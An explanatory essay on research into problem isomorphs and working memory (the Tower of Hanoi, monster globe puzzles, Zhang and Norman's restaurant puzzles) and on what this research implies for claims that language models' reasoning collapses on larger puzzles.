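# What problem isomorph research says about using puzzles to measure machine reasoning

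## The puzzles, the models and the argument in question

A problem isomorph is a puzzle that has the same underlying structure as another puzzle but different wording or materials. Psychologists have studied such puzzles since the 1970s and have found that people can struggle with one version and easily solve another. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple used four classic puzzles to test language models. They increased the size of each puzzle step by step and reported that the models' accuracy collapsed to about zero beyond some size. They took this as a sign of a limit on the models' ability to reason.

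Whether they were right depends on what can be learned about a model's reasoning when it solves a small puzzle but fails a large one of the same kind. That depends on what "the same kind" means and on what grows when a puzzle gets larger.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Both the human research and the work on language models use the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle the French mathematician Édouard Lucas published in 1883. It has three pegs in a row, and disks of different sizes are stacked on the left peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the right peg, one disk at a time. Only the top disk of a stack may move, and it may never land on a smaller disk.

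Number the disks from 1 (the smallest) to 3 (the largest). Shojaee and colleagues printed this solution for three disks in their instructions to the models, as an example of the answer they wanted:

1. Disk 1 from left to right
2. Disk 2 from left to middle
3. Disk 1 from right to middle
4. Disk 3 from left to right
5. Disk 1 from middle to left
6. Disk 2 from middle to right
7. Disk 1 from left to right

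The fourth move transfers the largest disk. The three moves before it put the two smaller disks on the middle peg, out of the way, and the three moves after it put them back on top of the largest. Each set of three moves is itself a solution of the two-disk puzzle, with the pegs in different roles.

The same plan works for any number of disks N, the puzzle size. The solver moves the N − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the goal peg, then moves the N − 1 smaller disks on top of it. If T(N) is the number of moves, then T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1.

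No shorter route exists, because the largest disk cannot leave its peg until all the smaller ones are stacked on one other peg, and moving them there is a full puzzle of size N − 1. After the largest disk's last move, the smaller ones are again stacked on one other peg, and moving them onto the largest disk is a second puzzle of size N − 1.

One disk takes one move, so the formula gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. Adding 1 to both sides gives T(N) + 1 = 2(T(N − 1) + 1), so T(N) + 1 doubles with each added disk. Its value is 2 for one disk, so T(N) = 2^N − 1. This is the puzzle's solution length, the smallest number of moves that solves it. Eight disks need 255 moves, ten need 1,023 and twelve need 4,095, although the plan stays as short as it was for three disks.

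### States, moves and the problem space

The usual vocabulary for such puzzles comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's book *Human Problem Solving* (1972). The psychologist John Anderson's *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993) explains it with the three-disk Tower of Hanoi. A state is one arrangement of the disks on the pegs. A move, which Newell and Simon call an "operator", turns one state into another and has a condition for when it applies. A puzzle's problem space is all the states it can be in and the legal moves that join them.

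Three disks on three pegs give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states, because each disk can be on any peg wherever the others are. The size rule allows only one order of disks on a peg, so order adds no further states. The solver has three legal moves from 24 of these states. In the other three, the whole stack is on one peg and only the smallest disk is free, so the solver has two. A map of the problem space has 27 points and 39 lines, and the seven-move solution passes through eight of the points. With ten disks there are 59,049 states, of which the shortest solution visits 1,024.

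The map also contains many puzzles besides the standard one. In *Homomorphisms between problem spaces*, Brancaccio and Stefanutti (2024) define a problem as a pair of different states where the solver can reach the second from the first. By that definition, the three-disk map holds 27 × 26 = 702 problems, including "move the whole stack from left to right".

A solver does not need to know the map to solve the puzzle. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, lists the minimum that a solver must take from the instructions: the starting state, the operators and a way to tell whether a state is a solution. Everything else follows logically from these, but people do not see all that follows from what they know. VanLehn remarks that someone may solve a puzzle several times and still misjudge how many states it has. Anderson notes that Newell and Simon likewise supposed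 that solvers generate states as they go. The problem space, a mathematical object, should therefore be distinguished from the representation, which is how a particular solver holds the states and rules, in memory or in the surroundings.

### What makes two puzzles isomorphic

VanLehn defines two problem spaces as isomorphic if there is a one-to-one correspondence between their states and between their moves, such that whenever a move joins two states in one space, the corresponding move joins the corresponding states in the other. For two puzzles to match as tasks, their start states must also correspond, as must their goal states. VanLehn applies the definition to the "intended" problem space, the one that people familiar with the puzzle would assign to it, because a newcomer may misread the instructions and work on a different problem.

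A very small example is a card game for two. Nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, lie face up. The players take turns picking one, and the first to hold three cards that add up to 15 wins. The game looks like an exercise in arithmetic until someone lays the cards out like this:

```
8  1  6
3  5  7
4  9  2
```

Every row, every column and both diagonals add up to 15. *Game of Fifteen*, a University of Kentucky teaching note, lists all the sets of three different cards with that sum. The eight sets are exactly the eight lines of the square. Picking a card is therefore the same as marking a cell in tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses).

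Suppose the first player takes 5, the second takes 1, and the first takes 8. The second player must now take 2 to stop the first from making 15 with 8, 5 and 2. The first player then takes 4 and is certain to win, because both 3 (with 8 and 4) and 6 (with 5 and 4) would complete a 15 and the opponent can take only one of them. On the grid, this is the familiar fork in which a player holds the centre and two corners, with two open lines.

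The two games have the same positions and winning strategies, but they differ in how a player reads a position. Dou, Ziemkiewicz and colleagues (2010) point out in *Comparing different levels of interaction constraints for deriving visual problem isomorphs* that a card player has to add to find a winning set, while a tic-tac-toe player can find it by looking.

The Tower of Hanoi also has isomorphs, including some with no disks or pegs. One uses three-letter strings made of A, B and C. The task is to turn AAA into CCC by changing one letter at a time, and a letter may change only if neither its old value nor its new one appears to its left. Each letter gives the peg of one disk, starting with the smallest disk, and the rule about letters to the left is equivalent to the two rules about top disks and sizes. The shortest solution is AAA, CAA, CBA, BBA, BBC, ABC, ACC, CCC. Its seven changes match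 the seven moves above one for one.

A four-disk Tower of Hanoi is not an isomorph of the three-disk version, because its 81 states cannot be matched one to one with the other's 27. VanLehn calls the two different tasks in the same task domain. Their problem spaces are still closely related. The four-disk space consists of three copies of the three-disk space, one for each position of the largest disk, joined at the few places where that disk can move.

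Two puzzles can use the same materials without being isomorphs. Suppose the three-disk Tower of Hanoi had an extra rule that a disk may move only to a neighbouring peg. The puzzle would still have 27 states, but the rule removes some of the moves between them, and the shortest solution grows from seven moves to 26, passing through every state. A reader who skimmed the instructions could easily mistake this version for the ordinary puzzle.

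In the river-crossing puzzle that Shojaee and colleagues used, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. It resembles the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank. But missionaries are interchangeable and agents are not, so several states of the actors' puzzle correspond to a single state of the other. Brancaccio and Stefanutti study many-to-one matches of this kind, which they call homomorphisms. Puzzles matched this way share some structure but can still differ in what a solver must keep track of.

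Experimenters in the two bodies of research change different parts of a puzzle. Those who write an isomorph change the materials or the cover story, meaning the objects and narrative in which the puzzle is told, but keep the problem space. Adding a disk changes the problem space under the same cover story.

### Reasoning models and their limits on output

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate thinking, also in tokens, before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, this thinking takes up room in the model's context window (the amount of text it can work with at once) even when the user cannot see it. An output limit caps the number of tokens in a response. In OpenAI's systems, the cap covers the thinking and the final answer together, according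 to guidance quoted in the forum thread *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*. Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens for most of the models they tested. They asked for the complete list of moves, both in the final answer and whenever a model explored a possible solution in its thinking. Each disk added to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the length of that list, but the token limit stays the same.

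### From a failed puzzle to a limit on reasoning

The argument starts from the observation that a model solves a puzzle at small sizes but fails above a certain size. Moving from this observation to a claim about reasoning requires four assumptions.

1. A larger N demands more reasoning.
2. A wrong or missing move list shows failed reasoning.
3. The result does not depend on the form in which the model receives the puzzle.
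4. Results on these puzzles hold for reasoning in general.

**Conclusion:** the model's ability to reason gives out beyond some level of complexity.

These steps are a reconstruction; Shojaee and colleagues do not set out their case this way, and they hedge parts of it. For instance, they treat N as a fine control over difficulty only within one puzzle. They decline to say which puzzles are harder for a model, because that may depend on how often each puzzle appeared in its training data. Even within one puzzle, the assumption that N controls difficulty needs support. Adding up a thousand numbers takes longer than adding up ten and gives more chances for error, but it does not obviously take more reasoning.

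The second assumption is in the scoring. A program checks each move against the rules, and one illegal move anywhere in the list makes the whole answer wrong, though a legal solution longer than the minimum still passes. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that this method assumes reasoning "can be perfectly validated step by step", which may not be possible in less orderly domains. A wrong list also doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning behind it was wrong, since a solver can understand the plan completely and still write down a wrong peg at move 90.

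They say much less about the form of the puzzle. Their paper gives one prompt template for each puzzle and does not list wording among its limitations. The research on isomorphs is most directly relevant here. The letter puzzle has the same N, solution length and map of states as three disks on three pegs. If a solver managed one and failed the other, the failure could not be due to anything the two have in common. The research also bears on the first assumption, because if people find one isomorph harder than another at equal N, then N alone does not determine how hard a puzzle is.

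Shojaee and colleagues call their puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" that may not capture the variety of real problems. But they conclude, more broadly than that caveat suggests, that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

The assumptions can fail separately, with different consequences. If the fourth fails, the experiments could still reveal a limit on reasoning about these puzzles. If the third also fails, that limit might hold only for the puzzles as worded. If the second fails, a wrong list might reflect a copying error or an answer cut short, so the score would no longer show whether the model had reasoned badly.

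## How the same puzzle becomes harder in another form

John Hayes and Herbert Simon published papers in 1974, 1976 and 1977 on isomorphs of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, including two kinds of puzzle about monsters holding globes. People took about twice as long to solve one kind as the other. In 1985 Hayes, Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky compared a wider range of isomorphs. The hardest took people up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original puzzle with disks and pegs. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, recount this work and explain the differences by the limits of working memory, the small store in which people hold whatever they are thinking about.

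### The monster puzzles

There are three monsters, one small, one medium and one large, and three globes in the same three sizes. The solver has to arrange things so that each monster holds a globe of its own size. In the version called Monster Move, the monsters pass globes to one another:

1. Only one globe changes hands at a time.
2. A monster with two globes may part only with the larger.
3. No monster may receive a globe while it holds a larger one.

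In Monster Change, each monster keeps its globe and alters the globe's size:

1. Only one globe changes size at a time.
2. If two globes are the same size, only the larger of the two monsters holding them may change its globe.
3. No monster may give its globe a size that a larger monster's globe already has.

In Monster Move, the globes correspond to disks and the monsters to pegs. The size order is reversed, because only the smallest disk on a peg can move, while only the largest globe a monster holds can move. The large globe therefore corresponds to disk 1, the smallest disk.

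The correspondence in Monster Change is less obvious. The monsters are the disks, again with the sizes reversed, and the three globe sizes are the pegs. Two monsters whose globes are the same size correspond to two disks on one peg, and the larger monster is the disk on top. Changing a monster's globe from small to large corresponds to moving a disk from the left peg to the right one.

The table shows one solution in all three versions. The left, middle and right pegs correspond to the small, medium and large monsters in Move, and to the small, medium and large globe sizes in Change.

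| | Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Disk 1 on left, disk 3 on middle, disk 2 on right | Small monster has the large globe, medium monster the small one, large monster the medium one | Large monster has a small globe, small monster a medium one, medium monster a large one |
| Move 1 | Disk 1 from left to right | Large globe from small monster to large monster | Large monster's globe from small to large |
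| Move 2 | Disk 3 from middle to left | Small globe from medium monster to small monster | Small monster's globe from medium to small |
| Move 3 | Disk 1 from right to left | Large globe from large monster to small monster | Large monster's globe from large to small |
| Move 4 | Disk 2 from right to middle | Medium globe from large monster to medium monster | Medium monster's globe from large to medium |
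| Move 5 | Disk 1 from left to right | Large globe from small monster to large monster | Large monster's globe from small to large |

The shortest solution from this start is five moves long, the same length as in the monster puzzles that Kotovsky and Kushmerick analysed.

A solver might want to begin with move 2, which takes disk 3 straight to its final place. In the disk version, this is illegal at the start because the smaller disk 1 is on the left peg. In Monster Move, it is illegal because the small monster, who would receive the small globe, is holding the large one. In Monster Change, it is illegal because the large monster's globe is already small, so the small monster may not shrink its own to that size. The obstacle is at the same point of the problem space in all three versions, and move 1 removes it each time, but the solver has to do different things to notice it.

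### What a matching problem space rules out

VanLehn gives average times of 29.39 minutes for the hardest isomorph in the 1985 study and 1.83 minutes for the easiest. Lewis and Spoor's *Thinking With a Mouse* (1993) gives nearly the same times, half an hour for Monster Change and under two minutes for the Tower of Hanoi, but credits them to the 1977 paper.

The search space can't explain these times. In the classic account of problem solving as a search through a problem space, one puzzle might be harder than another because it has more states, a more distant goal, or more moves to choose from at each step. But isomorphs have the same number of states, shortest solutions of the same length, and the same number of legal moves at corresponding positions. A wrong move also takes the same number of moves to correct in either version.

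Lewis and Spoor count more possible arrangements in the easier puzzle than in the harder one, before the solver takes the rules into account. Three disks can stand on three pegs in 60 ways, because one disk may lie above or below another, while three monsters can each hold a globe of any of three sizes in only 27 ways. The disk puzzle is easier despite this, partly because physical disks rule out many arrangements without any effort by the solver.

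The match is limited to the intended problem spaces, the ones an expert would draw. VanLehn reports that Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon supposed that people search a finer-grained space, in which one of the expert's moves takes several mental steps. So the experiments rule out the expert's space as the cause of the difference in difficulty, but they don't rule out a difference in the mental steps people take.

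New characters alone do not make a puzzle harder. VanLehn reports that when several investigators replaced the missionaries and cannibals of the river-crossing puzzle with elves and men or other pairs of creatures, neither solution times nor patterns of moves changed measurably. In 1988, he found it unclear why some rewritings matter and others do not. One plausible reason is that counting elves on a riverbank is the same task as counting missionaries, whereas Monster Change requires the solver to compare imagined sizes instead of objects in view.

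A later experiment found the same order of difficulty. Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave 37 people a dozen problems in each of three versions, with a standardised on-screen interface. Monster Move was the hardest, a version about stripping paint came next, and the ordinary Tower of Hanoi was the easiest. But average times stayed below 100 seconds a problem, so monster puzzles do not always take the half hour they took in the earlier work, and the size of the gap depends a good deal on how much people practise and how the experimenter presents the task.

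### The cost of checking one move

In one experiment that Kotovsky and Kushmerick describe, people briefly saw single moves and judged whether each was legal. The more things they had to picture to decide, the longer they took to respond.

In Monster Move, people compared two globes fairly quickly when the same monster held both, as in the rule about which globe may leave. They were slower when different monsters held the globes, as in the rule about which monster may receive one. Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute this to the solver having to remember one globe while attending to the other. Monster Change is more demanding because the solver must first imagine a globe at its new size and then compare it with the others, so every move requires imagining one more item than the equivalent move in Monster Move.

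The illegal opening move is harder to rule out in Monster Change than in Monster Move. In Monster Move, the solver pictures the small globe arriving at the small monster and sees that a larger globe is already there. In Monster Change, the solver pictures the small monster's globe shrunk, looks for another globe of that size, finds one with the large monster, and then has to compare the two monsters. The solver must keep track of the fact that the globes are the same size but the monsters are not, and can easily reverse the two.

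These checks correctly predicted the isomorphs' order of difficulty. But Kotovsky and Kushmerick point out that the differences in time per move were far too small to account for the differences in total time. Slightly slower checks must have lengthened solutions by many minutes in some way beyond the time they added to each move.

### Slow exploration and a fast finish

The order of people's moves showed that they solved the puzzles in two phases. They spent most of their time in an exploratory phase, moving slowly and often illegally, and ended it as far from the goal as they had started. Then, in the last minute or so, they went almost directly to the solution with few errors. This final phase looked nearly the same in every isomorph, but the exploratory phase lasted longer in the harder ones.

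Anyone who reaches the goal, even by moving at random, must make some final run of moves towards it, so the run itself is weak evidence of a change in the solver. The timing within the run is better evidence. People paused for longer before the first and third of the last five moves than before the others. This fits the solution in the table, where move 1 clears the way for move 2 and move 3 clears the way for move 4, because someone who planned the moves in pairs would pause before each pair. Someone who planned each move separately would have no reason to alternate between long and short pauses, and someone who had planned all five at once would pause only at the beginning.

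This kind of planning means setting a subgoal, a smaller aim that has to be met first. In the final phase, people made such pairs of moves well above the rate expected by chance. In the exploratory phase, even near its end, when a position called for a pair, they completed it as a pair no more often than expected by chance.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick conclude that people explored for so long because they could not yet plan two moves ahead. Remembering and applying the rules took up the memory they needed for planning. With practice, the rules became easier to apply, which freed enough memory to plan two moves at a time. Two of these pairs and one more move solved the puzzle. On this account, a small extra memory demand in each rule check can add many minutes, because it keeps the solver from planning at all.

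### A program with room for about five items

To see whether this account could produce the behaviour, Kotovsky and Kushmerick wrote a program that solved the puzzles under the same restrictions. It consisted of 21 productions, which are if–then rules for what to do next, and a working memory that could hold about five items. Four kinds of load competed for that space:

- **Image load:** the monsters and globes that the solver has to picture for a move.
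- **Spatial load:** the number of separate places the solver has to picture.
- **Subgoal load:** the subgoals waiting to be carried out.
- **Rule load:** the effort of remembering the puzzle rule that the solver is checking.

The program added up the four loads. When the total was five, each item in memory had a 50% chance of dropping out. That chance fell quickly towards zero at lower totals and rose quickly towards certainty at higher ones. Kotovsky and Kushmerick chose this steep curve to imitate the results of memory-span tests, in which people do well up to a certain number of items and then fail abruptly.

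The researchers set the initial rule loads mainly by counting the clauses in each rule, supported by data on how long people took to learn to repeat it. In Monster Move, the rule about which globe may leave had a load of 3 and the rule about where it may go had a load of 4. The corresponding loads in Monster Change were 4 and 5. Holding the harder Change rule therefore filled all five places in the program's memory, leaving no room to represent even one globe. The harder Move rule left one place, which was still not enough to represent a comparison between two monsters and hold a subgoal as well.

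When overloaded, the program could lose a legality check and make an illegal move, lose its current subgoal, or retreat to an easier but less useful move. A separate memory for recent moves helped prevent loops, though it stored each move only half the time. If the program got stuck repeating itself, it chose at random from a short list of alternatives.

The program learned from breaking rules. Each time it broke one, it had to take the move back, as the human participants did when the experimenters showed them the broken rule again. The load of that rule then fell to 1 with a probability of 0.6 in Monster Move and 0.3 in Monster Change, so the drop took an average of 1.7 violations in Move and 3.3 in Change. Once the loads had fallen, the program could keep a subgoal in memory long enough to act on it, and it usually finished with the same long-short-long-short-short pattern as people.

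### How well the program matched people

Kotovsky and Kushmerick ran the program 25 times on each of four problems, two starting positions for each version, and compared it with groups of 10 to 20 people. The average numbers of moves were close:

| Problem | Legal moves, program | Legal moves, people | Illegal moves, program | Illegal moves, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change, first start | 12 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
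| Change, second start | 17 | 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Move, first start | 12 | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| Move, second start | 17 | 15 | 11 | 8 |

People made an average of 15.5 legal moves in each version across the two starts. They made more illegal moves in Monster Change, 12 against 8.5, but the two puzzles would seem equally hard if only legal moves were counted. If these groups showed the usual difference in solution time, people must have spent much of the extra time thinking between moves.

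In a stricter test, Kotovsky and Kushmerick compared the moves the program and the people chose from each of the 27 states. The correlation averaged 0.73 over the four problems, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of that could come from the puzzle itself, since any solver has few moves to choose from, so they also tested a program that moved at random. Its correlation with people averaged 0.44, and the timing of its final moves did not resemble people's.

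So the shape of the problem space does explain some of what people do. At move 3 in the table, for example, the solver has to take disk 1 off the peg where it will finish. Donnarumma, Maisto and Pezzulo (2016), in *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling*, note that people have trouble with such counterintuitive moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Their program made similar mistakes when it chose subgoals by how close a state looked to the goal. But this difficulty occurs at corresponding points in every isomorph, so it cannot by itself make one version slower to solve than another.

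The match between program and people supports the memory account but doesn't settle it. Kotovsky and Kushmerick chose the limit of five for these data and set different learning rates for the two versions, so they built part of the difference between Move and Change into the program. They also caution that the times they derived from it are only a rough guide. The program reproduces the choice and order of moves much more convincingly than it explains why one version takes 2 or 16 times as long as another.

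### Other reasons for the slow start

John Anderson, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), explained the two phases as a change in which method is worth the effort. Early on, people do better with hill climbing, which means picking whichever move seems to lead closer to the goal. Later it becomes worth the effort to use means-ends analysis, which means working out what stands in the way and setting subgoals to remove it. Kotovsky and Kushmerick argued instead that planning is almost impossible at first because it does not fit into memory. They called Anderson's analysis "very interesting" but did not test it against theirs. An experiment could compare the two explanations by giving people a strong reason to plan from the first move. If the effort is what holds them back, they should plan sooner. A reward would help much less if they lacked the memory.

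Lewis and Spoor attribute the difficulty instead to what people can imagine. Ordinary objects move but keep their size, and people follow such movements easily. A globe that grows or shrinks on command is unlike anything they know. On this view, the solver can remember the current state of Monster Change well enough but struggles to foresee the states that could follow.

Lewis and Spoor's evidence begins with the 1985 study, in which Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon built physical monsters whose balloons the solver could inflate and deflate with valves. The balloons kept the current state in view, so they should have helped if the difficulty lay in remembering it. But people who used them took an average of 19 minutes, against 14 for a control group. Lewis and Spoor then had 20 students solve the puzzles by clicking on a screen, while six worked with pencil and paper. The students at the screen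 solved Monster Change in about half the time and made more than twice as many moves. They could try a change, look at the result and take it back, so they had less need to imagine it.

The experiment was small, and its six paper-and-pencil solvers averaged 42 minutes, three times as long as the 1985 control group. Lewis and Spoor suspect that the two studies drew on different populations. Individual times also varied widely around the averages. Most of the students at the screen finished Monster Change within 15 minutes, but two needed nearly the full hour-long session.

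People expect things to keep their properties, which psychologists call object constancy. This expectation could explain why Change is harder than Move, but not why Move is harder than the Tower of Hanoi, since the globes in Move keep their sizes as disks do. The number of rules a solver has to keep in mind better explains that second gap, because physical disks and pegs leave the solver less to remember.

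### Taking memory away

Reducing the memory available to the solver without changing the puzzle tests the memory account more directly. Reber and Kotovsky did this in *Learning and Problem Solving Under a Memory Load* (1992), using an isomorph of the Chinese ring puzzle, in which the solver has to free interlocked rings from a bar. Kotovsky and Simon had studied the original puzzle in *What makes some problems really hard* (1990).

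The difficulty of the ring puzzle also depends on its form. *Implicit Learning in Problem Solving* (Reber and Kotovsky, 1997) reports solution times of up to ten hours and attributes them to the trouble people have in telling what counts as a move. The isomorph, Balls and Boxes, usually takes five to ten minutes. Five balls sit in five boxes on a screen, and the solver has to get them all out. A ball can move in or out only when its box is open, so the solver can see all the legal moves. The two times do not give a ratio comparable to the 16 to 1 above, because ten hours is an extreme and five to ten minutes is typical.

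The boxes open according to a rule that the solver is not told. The rightmost ball can always move. Any other ball can move only if its right-hand neighbour is in its box and all the balls further to the right are out. This produces 32 states in a single line, with the start 21 moves from the goal. At every state except the two ends, the solver can only step forward or go back. A person who never undid a move would finish in 21 moves, or in 41 if they started in the wrong direction and had to turn back at the far end. Very few people do this the first time, because the goal is to empty the boxes and the right path sometimes requires putting balls back.

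In the 1992 experiment, 76 students solved the puzzle twice while a recording played a letter every three seconds. Some had to remember the last letter, others the last two or the last three, and a control group could ignore the letters. On the first solution, each step up in memory load added about 26 moves. On the second solution, everyone needed far fewer moves, and the memory task no longer made a measurable difference.

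The added load therefore interfered with learning how the puzzle worked. Once people had learned enough, they could solve it with the same load on their memory. This fits Kotovsky and Kushmerick's account of a long exploratory phase in which solvers learn to handle the rules with little effort. The students also showed the familiar two phases, and their final run averaged 18.5 moves the first time they solved the puzzle.

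The participants' explanations of what they had done are harder to reconcile with planning. When Reber and Kotovsky asked them to write down how the puzzle worked, the median answer scored 1.5 on a scale from 1 (no relevant information) to 5. Only one of the 76 stated that it was a good strategy not to undo the previous move. Reber and Kotovsky reproduced the main pattern with a program that had no subgoals. It was more likely to choose moves that removed balls, and it gradually became less likely to reverse its moves. A sudden fast finish can thus come from slow learning that the solver is unaware of. In the monster puzzles, the evidence for planning has to come from the timing of the moves.

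### Different forms at one size

All these comparisons keep the puzzle the same size and change its form. They show that N alone does not determine difficulty, since people can take 16 times as long on one version as on another when N is three in both. If a person took the same time over every move of the Tower of Hanoi, making the puzzle 16 times as long by adding disks would mean going from three disks to about seven, or from 7 moves to 127.

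These studies don't test what happens when N grows within one form. An extra disk may well make the Tower of Hanoi harder for people, but the studies don't show what kind of difficulty it would add. Their puzzles have only 27 or 32 states, and their main explanation depends on a human memory that holds about five items. A language model can work from thousands of tokens of its own earlier text, so there is no reason to expect the same versions to be hard for it. Finding out whether form matters to models would take experiments on models.

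The harder versions in these experiments mostly took people longer to solve. People who needed half an hour for Monster Change spent most of it making no progress, then finished about as fast as people with an easy version. An experimenter who ended the test after ten minutes would probably have recorded many of them as unable to solve a puzzle they went on to solve.

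## Rules kept in memory and rules built into objects

Someone who plays the Tower of Hanoi with wooden disks doesn't need to remember that only the top disk of a stack can move, because they can't pull a lower disk out from under the others. In Monster Move, the solver has to remember the corresponding rule, that a monster may give away only its larger globe. Zhang and Norman (1994) studied this difference in a series of experiments in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*. They call a rule internal if the solver has to memorise it from the instructions, and external if the materials enforce it, so that people follow it without being told.

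### Oranges and coffee cups

In Zhang and Norman's main cover story, three customers in a restaurant with strange customs have each ordered an orange of a different size. The waitress has put all three oranges on one plate and has to get each to the right customer. She may use only one hand and may not set an orange on the table, since a spare hand or a patch of table would serve as a fourth peg. Up to four rules apply:

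- **One at a time:** only one orange moves at a time.
- **Landing:** an orange may go only to a plate where it will be the largest.
- **Leaving:** only the largest orange on a plate may leave it.
- **Sharing:** the smallest and largest oranges may not share a plate unless the medium one is there too.

Without the sharing rule, this is an isomorph of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, with the largest orange as disk 1. Nothing about an orange enforces the landing and leaving rules, so the solver has to remember them.

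Another version replaces the oranges with three full cups of coffee, which the solver can stack. Setting a small cup on a larger full one would spill the coffee, and the solver can't pick up a cup on its own while another stands on it. These physical constraints replace the landing rule and the leaving rule, respectively, so the instructions need to include only the rule that one cup moves at a time.

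Zhang and Norman concede that the spill rule is not a rigid physical constraint. A solver could put the small cup down and cause a spill, but people who imagine themselves as waiters know they shouldn't. The rule therefore depends on what they know about restaurants as well as on the cups.

### When extra rules change the puzzle

In Experiment 1A, 24 students solved four versions of the orange puzzle with different sets of rules, all of which they had to memorise. They could start only after reciting the rules twice without a mistake.

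Each added rule changes the problem space, so these versions are not isomorphs. Suppose the oranges start on the middle plate, and the large one has to end up on the left, the medium one in the middle and the small one on the right. With only the one-at-a-time rule, this takes two moves. With the leaving rule, it takes four, because the solver must take the large and medium oranges off before the small one and then bring the medium one back. The landing rule raises the number of moves to seven, and the sharing rule, which also removes six of the 27 states, raises it to eight.

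Experiment 1B gave another 24 students the same sets of rules, but the materials enforced everything except moving one thing at a time. Paper straws that fitted inside one another enforced the leaving rule, the coffee cups enforced leaving and landing, and specially shaped cups of tea enforced all three. To compare puzzles of different solution lengths, Zhang and Norman divided each time by the minimum number of moves. Zhang (1991), in *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task*, gives the averages:

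| Rules in force | Solution length | Seconds per minimum move, all rules memorised (1A) | Seconds per minimum move, only one rule memorised (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| One at a time, leaving | 4 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| One at a time, leaving, landing | 7 | 21.5 | 9.0 |
| All four | 8 | 18.5 | 12.5 |

The easiest and hardest puzzles still differ by a factor of nearly ten after the division. Total times range from about five seconds to two and a half minutes. But this spread comes from both remembering rules and a changed problem space.

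Comparing the two experiments row by row separates these effects better. Both groups did the same task in the top row and took almost the same time, so they were probably about equally able. With three rules, the group that had to memorise them all took more than twice as long as the other group. It also made about two errors per game, while nobody in Experiment 1B made any error in any version.

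The sharing rule slowed students down in the experiment where the materials enforced it. In the experiment where students had to memorise it, they were slightly faster with the rule than without it, though that difference could be chance. They also strayed less from the shortest route. Zhang and Norman suggest that students who were busy remembering rules could not plan and made whatever moves were allowed, so having fewer choices helped.

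### The same problem space with the rules moved

In Experiment 2, the strict test with isomorphs, eighteen students each solved three puzzles that had the same 27 states and a solution length of seven, and differed only in the number of rules to memorise. The middle version, a story about doughnuts, used plastic rings on poles and was in effect the ordinary Tower of Hanoi.

| Materials | Rules to memorise | Average time (seconds) | Average moves | Average errors |
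|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges on plates | 3 | 131.0 | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Rings on poles | 2 | 83.0 | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Cups of coffee | 1 | 53.9 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

Students took 2.4 times as long with the oranges as with the coffee cups, a much smaller gap than in the 1985 study, where the hardest version took 16 times as long as the easiest. They made about 1.7 times as many moves with the oranges and spent about 1.4 times as long on each, so the extra time came more from additional moves than from slower ones. The difference between oranges and coffee was statistically reliable, but the difference between rings and coffee was not.

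Every error broke a rule that the student had to remember, so the few errors with the coffee must all have broken the one-at-a-time rule. Few students could state the external rules afterwards, although they had followed them throughout.

Zhang and Norman give two possible reasons why external rules help. People can check them by looking, which leaves more memory for planning, much as Kotovsky and Kushmerick argued about the monster puzzles. The cups may also hint at a good plan. A small cup can't go on top of a larger one, so it is easy to see that the smallest cup should reach its place first. Students did this in 16 of 18 games with the coffee, 11 of 18 with the oranges and 10 of 18 with the rings, so the hint can't explain why the rings were easier than the oranges.

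In Experiment 3, solvers had to keep all the rules in memory, and the isomorphs differed in how they represented the disks' sizes and the pegs. Each could be represented by size, colour or location, which gives nine isomorphs, and each of 36 students solved three of them. In one, the solver turned three cylinders of different sizes, each with a small, a medium and a large circle on its three sides. Turning a cylinder to show another circle corresponded to moving a disk to another peg.

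Students were faster and made fewer errors when the pegs were locations than when they were sizes or colours. This fits the monster puzzles, where the pegs correspond to places (the monsters) in Monster Move but to sizes in the harder Monster Change.

Another result fits the theory less well. When colours stood for the disks' sizes, students had to memorise that red ranked above green and green above yellow, whereas they could see the order of real sizes. Yet the colour version was not reliably harder. Zhang and Norman suppose that learning the order was trivial compared with the rest of the task, so having something extra to remember does not always make a puzzle measurably harder.

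### Seeing the board

Materials can also help by showing the current state, even if they enforce no rules. Lewis and Spoor's screen halved the time people needed for Monster Change, although it accepted any single change, even pulling a disk from the bottom of a stack. The program acted on a broken rule only when a student reached the goal and pressed "finish". It then sent half the students back to their last legal position and the other half to the start, and the two groups' times did not differ reliably.

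Enforced rules therefore can't explain the benefit. Some of it may come from the instructions, because only the pencil-and-paper group had to think aloud. On the ordinary Tower of Hanoi, students who used the screen took longer and averaged over 40 moves, compared with 10.5 on paper.

Gunzelmann and Blessing attribute the order of difficulty among their three puzzles to how much of each rule set people can infer from the display. Most of the Tower of Hanoi's rules are apparent from the disks and pegs, some of the paint puzzle's rules are not apparent, and people have to learn all of Monster Move's rules. They conclude that building rules into the representation makes problems easier in "virtually any task domain". That claim goes well beyond their experiment, which used three versions of one puzzle and did not vary the number of built-in rules separately.

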